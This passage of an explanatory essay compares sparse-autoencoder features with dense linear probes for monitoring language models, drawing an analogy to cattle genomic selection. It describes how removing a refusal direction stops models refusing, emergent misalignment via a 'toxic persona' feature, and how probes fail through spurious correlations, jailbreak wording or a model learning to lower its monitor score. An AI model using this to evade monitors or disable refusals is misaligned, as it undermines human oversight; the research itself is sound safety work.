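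These averages cover the five probes with the highest AUC, whatever their type, so they are more useful for deciding how to train a monitor than for deciding whether to use features. The study's feature classifiers also used 1,024 features each, far more than anyone would inspect one by one. The test by Kantamneni and colleagues is better evidence for a direct comparison with few examples, and it found no average gain from features even with very small training sets.

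### What the autoencoder misses

Researchers don't know which features a language model uses, so they can't check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the result shows that an autoencoder's features need not be the ones that generated the data.

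Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a flaw that makes some autoencoders look much better than they are. In the middle layers of many models, a few numbers in the activation take enormous values on certain tokens. As a result, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lies along a single direction. The autoencoder uses some of its features to rebuild that direction, and it can do so in many equally good ways. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point therefore produce different features for it. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's output had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

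The same direction inflates the share of variance that the autoencoder explains, which is the usual measure of its quality. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The error outside the dominant direction fell by a third in Qwen but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested. Even with this change, only 44 to 68 percent of features in the whole dictionary recurred.

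The flaw probably explains little of the gap in the two main detection studies. Both used Gemma 2 9B, the least affected of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined. With the type of autoencoder used in those studies, 75 percent of Gemma's top 50 features recurred without any fix, compared with about 12 percent in GPT-2. The flaw may matter more for detection in other models, but more reproducible features are not necessarily better detectors.

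### New combinations of familiar concepts

Dense probes also have a weakness (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*). A model may represent more concepts than its activation has numbers, in which case the concepts' directions overlap. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and three concepts add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) to it. A developer wants to detect the first concept. The training texts with the first concept also contain the second, so their activation is (1, 1). The training texts without it contain the second and third, so their activation is (−1, 0).

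A simple probe takes the difference between these two activations as its weights and puts the boundary halfway between them. Its score is 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, which is +2.5 for texts with the first concept and −2.5 for those without. A new text that combines the first and third concepts has an activation of (0, −1) and scores −1.5, so the probe misses the first concept. Another linear probe would classify all three cases correctly, but the developer had no reason to prefer it based on the training examples. With more concepts, there may be no linear probe that classifies every case correctly.

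Someone who knew the three directions, and knew that at most two concepts are present in any text, could solve the problem, because only the first and third concepts can add up to (0, −1). Sparse coding works this way, and it has to search for the right combination for each activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them present at a time, sparse coding needs an activation of about 920 numbers, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are rough.

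A sparse autoencoder should have the same advantage, but it replaces the search with a fixed calculation learned from the training texts. In experiments with artificial data, it also failed on new combinations, because the directions in its learned dictionary were substantially wrong. Replacing the fixed calculation with a full search using that dictionary did not close the gap, but a search with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

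They then tried a full search with a learned dictionary on real models. On the small model Pythia 70M, it was the only method trained without labels that beat a probe on raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat a standard type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets. This suggests better dictionaries could make features more competitive. But no method in the study learned a good dictionary when there were many concepts, and large language models probably represent a great many.

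### Steering a model's output

Steering means changing an activation while the model is writing:

new activation = h + c × direction

A larger c steers the model more strongly. The direction can be a feature's column in W₂. A direction that detects a concept well does not always steer well, because it can correlate with the concept without influencing the output.

In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while including a given concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method cannot score well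 by repeating "baseball" until the poem is unreadable.

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt was by far the most effective method.

Arad and colleagues argued in the same year that researchers had been choosing features badly. They gave each feature an input score, for how well its label fits the texts that activate it, and an output score, for how strongly it affects what the model writes. Few features scored highly on both. A developer who picks features by their labels will often get ones that respond to a concept but do little to make the model write about it.

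Jørgensen and Hansen built on this work with Gemma 2 9B. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions by topic, and looked for features active on posts with a particular tag. They dropped features with a low output score and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to the model, but worse than prompting.

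This shows that the original comparison underrated features, but the new one gives them several advantages. The researchers kept only the concepts for which they had found a good feature, whereas a developer usually starts with a concept and has to steer towards it. They also tuned the strength c separately for each feature, while Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. Finally, they needed tagged posts to find the features, so steering this way no longer works without labelled data.

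### What a feature's label describes

Researchers who want to use features they understand need accurate labels, but several findings suggest that labels can be wrong or incomplete. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The "living room" feature had a reasonable label, but the label didn't include the fact that the feature worked only in English.

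A label can also fit the texts that activate a feature and still give a poor idea of what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B with the label "AI self-disclaimer". The model normally said that it was an AI in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, a stronger push should have kept them coming. Instead, at a strength of 500 the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared. (The activations themselves had an average length of about 1,600.)

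Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of the change may have come from damage to the model. But when the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B against a similar feature, it stopped calling itself an AI and wrote as "we", with no sign of incoherence.

They also suppressed three features in Qwen whose labels related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers turned into sentences with placeholders where the content should have been. Random changes of the same size did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers. No one would have guessed from the labels that these features mattered for a recipe.

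These cases involve a few features in small models. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for coherent changes of style, they found no further cases, partly because strong pushes had already damaged the text. So it is unclear how often a label misdescribes a feature's effect. Before acting on a label, a developer should at least test the feature at several strengths and together with related features.

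### What each method is useful for

After their experiments, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They thought dense probes were accurate enough, and took little enough compute, to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour. They kept features for exploratory work, such as finding the cause of a strange failure or accidental patterns in a dataset. They were less sure that features were necessary even there, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar patterns with simpler methods.

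The two methods can also work in sequence. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of training models on human preferences. They used linear probes to find the layers where preferred and rejected answers differed most clearly, then trained sparse autoencoders on those layers to see which features had changed.

Many researchers who work on features replied that classification was the wrong test. A dense probe can find only concepts that a developer has already thought of and collected examples of. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal something nobody was looking for. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, one participant argued that learning without labels was the only way to learn anything new about a model. Another pointed out that when the labels reflect a human definition of harm,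 a probe fitted to those labels has a built-in advantage. The model might use a slightly different concept, and a feature that captured that concept would score worse on the human labels but could better predict what the model will do.

The DeepMind researchers accepted that discovery remained promising. They had tested the stronger claim that autoencoders break an activation down into a complete set of clear concepts. If that were true, they thought, features should have come closer to matching the performance of dense probes. One of them also doubted that features were better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that study only a model's outputs, which take less work because they don't require training an autoencoder.

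Marks, who had worked on an earlier study, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed that the experiments tested that claim. He argued that even with a perfect set of features, a classifier that uses only a few of them might not generalize better than a dense probe. If he is right, the detection results show that developers should use dense probes for detection, but are weaker evidence about how well autoencoders describe a model.

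Marks did not think discovery was the main benefit either, and put it at perhaps 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability. He saw more value in cases where developers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In his example, a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman, a dense probe fitted to that data cannot separate gender from profession. But a person who reads descriptions of the model's features can pick out the ones about gender and switch them off.

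His team had done this successfully, but other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. Another participant asked whether such cases would arise in practice, since a developer could spend the same effort collecting better data.

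## How far does the breeding comparison carry over to AI internals?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of livestock selection with reading activations, so the parallel is an inference from two separate literatures. Tan (2024) draws the closest published analogy, a medical one, in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model through its internal parts, and he compares using it for AI safety to curing diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. He writes that the genetic approach is powerful when it works, but that some diseases still have no effective treatment. He prefers to study how models behave, much as doctors might try several treatments and see which help. He does not discuss predictors fitted to the whole activation, which are the counterpart of genomic selection.

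AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) objects more broadly that explaining such complex systems part by part rests on a flawed assumption. Dairy breeding has a record of both approaches applied to the same traits, which these arguments lack.

### Matching the parts

| Cattle breeding | Language models |
|---|---|
| Marker data on one animal | Activation for one piece of text |
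| Trait, such as milk yield | Property or behaviour, such as a harmful request |
| QTL | Feature associated with the property |
| Marker-assisted selection | Classifier on a few chosen features |
| Genome-wide prediction | Dense probe |
| Reference population | Labelled examples |
| Progeny test | Watching what the model actually does |

The comparison is closest between genome-wide prediction and dense probes, which both use the whole input. BLUP on marker effects is ridge regression, and developers fit dense probes in almost the same way when they penalize squared weights. GBLUP predicts a calf from the records of the animals it resembles, and a penalized probe in effect scores a text by how much its activation resembles each labelled activation. If a new activation has zero similarity to all of them, its score is the constant b, whatever the text is about.

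The match between QTL and features is weaker. Geneticists find a QTL through its effect on a trait, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without labels. A feature is therefore more like an arbitrary stretch of chromosome until researchers use labelled examples to link it to the property.

Genomic selection also didn't require breeders to believe that any given marker affected the trait. TRANSGENE's *New publication* describes a study by James Lowe and Ann Bruce of how pig geneticists used markers. Michael Goddard, who published the 2001 method with two others, told them in an interview that a colleague had complained that he was "a geneticist who didn't study genes". Similarly, a developer can use a dense probe without assuming that its individual weights mean anything.

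### Lost signal and lucky features

The best argument for the comparison is statistical. Selecting only the strongest predictors discards any signal the others carry and makes the selected ones look more predictive than they are. Both problems arise whether the predictors are genetic markers or a model's internal features.

The second problem can be severe in a large dictionary. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,000 features, none of them related to harmful requests, and a developer has 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. If the features vary independently and normally, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations for each feature. The largest difference will be about 0.8 standard deviations by chance. On those 100 examples, that feature would appear to have an AUC of about 0.71, although its true AUC is 0.5.

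Developers can detect this error more easily than breeders could, because they only need to test the chosen feature on new examples, while breeders needed more families with trait records. The studies of features and dense probes used separate test data, so the winner's curse can't have inflated their final results for features. It may still have led the researchers to choose poor features.

### What a single direction means

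Researchers often report that one direction in a model's activations controls a behaviour. That direction may combine many small effects rather than act like a single large gene. A dense probe is one direction because its weights form one list of numbers. A breeder's list of 50,000 marker effects for a polygenic trait is also one direction, in a space with one axis per marker.

To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to express the direction as a combination of units, such as features. If the direction matches that of a single feature, the behaviour resembles a trait with one large gene. If it is an equal mixture of 100 features at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity with each is 0.1, and a developer who kept only three of them would keep 3 percent of its squared length. Breeders and developers therefore both have to choose whether to select the units first or fit all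 of them together.

### Refusal, personas and other behaviours

Refusal is the best-known candidate for a behaviour with one large cause. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models. For each model, they took the average activation over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. Removing the resulting direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

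Probes worked with fewer examples than a breeder would expect. If an activation had 4,096 numbers that varied independently, as chromosome segments nearly do, the Daetwyler formula would give an accuracy of at most 0.24 with 256 examples. Inheritance shuffles chromosome segments, so each calf gets a mixture of good and poor variants, and breeders have to estimate every segment's effect. In a model, thousands of numbers can shift together, in the same proportions, whenever a request is harmful, so a simple difference of averages can find the whole pattern. This is one reason to expect dense probes to need far fewer examples than genomic prediction.

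Later work found that refusal is more complex than the 2024 title suggests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions by optimizing their effect on the model's output. They found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones of directions whose positive mixtures all control it too.

Results from autoencoder features are similar. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a forum post, describes several abstract features for refusal in the small model Phi-3 Mini and steers the model with combinations of them. Tan looked for the parts of Gemma 2B responsible for refusal and found little of interest. He adds that autoencoders trained on a base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, do not capture the refusal direction. Refusal may be easy to control through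 one direction even if no single feature corresponds to it.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Persona Vectors* for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They instructed a model to show or avoid each trait and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. When they fine-tuned models on various datasets, the shift along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait. These vectors use the whole activation, so their success supports fitting all parts of the activation together, but it does not show that each trait has a single cause.

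The best evidence for choosing features comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied models that began to give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They looked for autoencoder features that had become more active, then steered the model with them to see which ones affected its behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect and also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones. Several other features contributed, so the misalignment looks more like milk fat percentage, which depends on *DGAT1* and many genes with smaller effects, than like a disease caused by one mutation. Like the enzyme experiment on *DGAT1*, the steering test went beyond correlation.

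Several behaviours may also share one direction. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer five agentic traits and concluded that they reflected one axis of agency. A developer who wants to change one of these traits may change the others too. Breeders know this problem from genes such as *DGAT1*, which affects both fat and protein yield.

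The behaviours that look most polygenic are harder to classify. Twenty features were not enough to detect new kinds of harmful request, but the autoencoder may have lacked the right one. The three Qwen features that mattered for recipes only in combination don't fit the additive model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed that suppressing all three at half strength changed the activations by about as much as suppressing one at full strength, but produced a different kind of output, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the damage. A method that adds up separate effects would miss the combined effect, whether it used three features or all of them.

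### Rare causes

Breeders mostly want to raise a population's average, so they rank genes by their share of the variance. That ranking can mislead an AI developer who worries about rare failures. *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), which applies the lesson of many-gene traits to psychiatry, gives the example of multiple sclerosis, which might explain less than 1 percent of the variation in depression but is almost the entire cause of it in a few patients.

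Suppose a feature is active on one prompt in 1,000 and raises the model's tendency to give dangerous answers by five standard deviations. It accounts for only about 2.4 percent of the variance in that tendency across prompts, but matters more than everything else on the prompts where it is active. Cattle breeders handled comparable cases with separate tests for recessive diseases. A developer might likewise need a detector for one known trigger in addition to a general probe.

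### Genes exist without the geneticist

Geneticists often knew only roughly where a QTL was, but there was a DNA change to find. Two groups independently found the same one in *DGAT1*.

It is less clear that a feature exists apart from the autoencoder that produced it. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain, different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, and training an autoencoder selects among them by favoring few active features. The selection depends on the training texts. Suppose a model represents France as (1, 0) and Paris as (0, 1), and every text about Paris also involves France. Texts about Paris then produce the activation (1, 1).

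A dictionary with separate items for France and Paris uses two active features for a text about Paris. A dictionary with one item for France alone, (1, 0), and one for France and Paris together, (1, 1), uses only one, so training favours it. But its "France" feature is then off for texts about Paris, and a developer who relied on the label would miss them. Researchers have found this failure, called feature absorption, in real autoencoders. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that no set of basic features stays the same across dictionary sizes.

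Autoencoder features are not arbitrary. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a study by Fereidouni and colleagues in which each feature responded to a narrower range of concepts than individual neurons did. Many important features also recur when researchers repeat the training. But marker-assisted selection worked best when breeders tested for a proven mutation, and autoencoders may not offer anything as well defined.

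### Measured outcomes and staged ones

Breeders had plenty of records from real cows on real farms, and milk was the outcome they cared about.

Developers can also collect data faster than breeders when the property is easy to recognize. A model can quickly write thousands of texts about New York, while breeders have to wait for a heifer to grow up. But real cases of harmful behaviour are rare, so researchers often have to stage them, such as by pressuring a model into contradicting itself or instructing it to be evil. A probe trained on these examples may learn to detect the pressure or the role-play, and then miss a model that deceives without either.

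Breeders could separate a bull's genetic merit from the effects of good farming because his daughters lived in many herds. A developer can similarly separate dishonesty from pressure by including honest answers given under pressure and dishonest answers given without it. If every dishonest example involves pressure and no honest one does, neither a probe nor a feature classifier can reliably tell dishonesty from pressure.

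Features learned from unlabelled text might have made up for scarce labels, but in the tests so far they have not.

### How long a correlation lasts

A marker and a gene close to it tend to be inherited together, so the association between them fades slowly. New records arrive every year, and breeders can use them to correct their estimates of marker effects before they become too inaccurate.

Nothing similar protects a probe. If harmful requests in the training data are mostly in English and the probe partly relies on this, the correlation can disappear as soon as a user writes in French. People who write jailbreaks also look for wording that a monitor will miss, a problem that cattle breeders don't face.

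Ordinary prompts can also cause errors if they combine many concepts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyse how other concepts interfere with a probe's reading. If 100 other concepts are active at full strength and each overlaps the probe by 0.02, the error could reach 2 when all the overlaps have the same sign, while the concept being measured would contribute only 1. With random signs, the overlaps would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.2. A probe can therefore perform well on typical texts and still fail badly on an unusual combination of concepts.

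Further training can change the activations, so developers may have to refit their probes and retrain the autoencoder after each update. A feature that causes the behaviour might last longer, as breeders expect of causal variants, but the "living room" feature showed that a good label doesn't guarantee this.

Training a model against an internal readout can also make the readout less trustworthy, because the model may learn to lower the score without changing the behaviour the score is meant to detect.

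### Choosing an animal and changing an activation

A breeder can select on a marker variant M that has no effect on milk yield itself, because a calf with M usually also carries Q, a nearby variant that raises it. But if a laboratory changed m to M in an embryo and left the nearby q alone, the edit would not increase the cow's milk yield.

Developers make that kind of change when they steer a model, so they need a direction that affects the output. AxBench (Wu and Arora, 2025) therefore scores methods separately on detecting concepts and on steering.

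The two tasks differ even in a linear model. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that stores a concept from the probe that reads it. Suppose a model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The output of a "cat" probe must not change with happiness, so its weights are (1, −1), while the "happy" probe has weights (0, 1). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happiness of 3 has an activation of (5, 3), from which the probes correctly recover 2 and 3.

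To make the text more about cats, a developer should add (1, 0), which raises the cat reading by 1 without changing happiness. Adding the probe's own weights, (1, −1), would raise the cat reading by 2 but lower happiness by 1. So when the stored directions overlap, the best direction for reading a concept is a poor choice for changing it.

*From Genomic Prediction to Genomic Design* (2025), a blog post, points out that breeders intervene too, since every round of selection changes the population on which they based their predictions. It argues that they should predict the future gain from choosing particular parents, which differs from the expected yield of a given genotype. Still, a developer who edits activations has a much stronger reason to find the cause than a breeder, who can use a marker as long as it is inherited with the causal gene.

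### When someone has to check the score

Farmers rarely need to know why a bull has a high breeding value, because his daughters will soon show whether the prediction was right. Someone reviewing flagged conversations often can't wait for an outcome, and has to decide whether a request scored high because it is dangerous or because the monitor reacted to something irrelevant. A dense probe is little help with this, because its score is the sum of thousands of small contributions from numbers with no individual meaning.

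One solution is to fit the probe to features. *making linear probes interpretable*, another forum post, describes a probe with a penalty that sets most feature weights to zero. The developer can then see which features matter, remove those that reflect a flaw in the data, and turn the rest into a steering direction. Yap used a similar conversion on a much larger model. But the probe can use only what the features capture, and in the DeepMind test the features lost information about harmful requests.

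A developer can instead keep the dense probe and use features to explain its score. Since the activation h equals the rebuilt activation ĥ plus an error, the score divides exactly into

score = sum of (feature strength × w·feature direction) + w·(h − ĥ) + constant

Suppose a flagged request scores 2.5. A feature for French text contributes 1.9, one for weapons 0.3 and all the others together 0.6. The autoencoder's error contributes 0.7, and the constant is −1.0. The reviewer would have good reason to suspect that the probe reacted to the language. If most of the score came from the error term, the reviewer would know that the features could not explain it.

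Geneticists have also begun to predict a trait first and then search for its individual causes. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) describes a method that trains a neural network to predict a trait from markers across the genome, then uses interpretability tools to find the markers the network relies on and calculates a p-value for each. The method found possible new loci in schizophrenia data from the Estonian Biobank.

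Such explanations depend on accurate labels. In the Phi-3 experiments, single features labelled "truthful" were most active on the correct answer to 56.1 percent of multiple-choice questions, while the model answered 68.8 percent correctly. A reviewer who took the label literally would be wrong on more than four questions in ten. Before relying on a feature to clear or accuse someone, the reviewer should read examples of the texts that activate it, including some that activate it only weakly.
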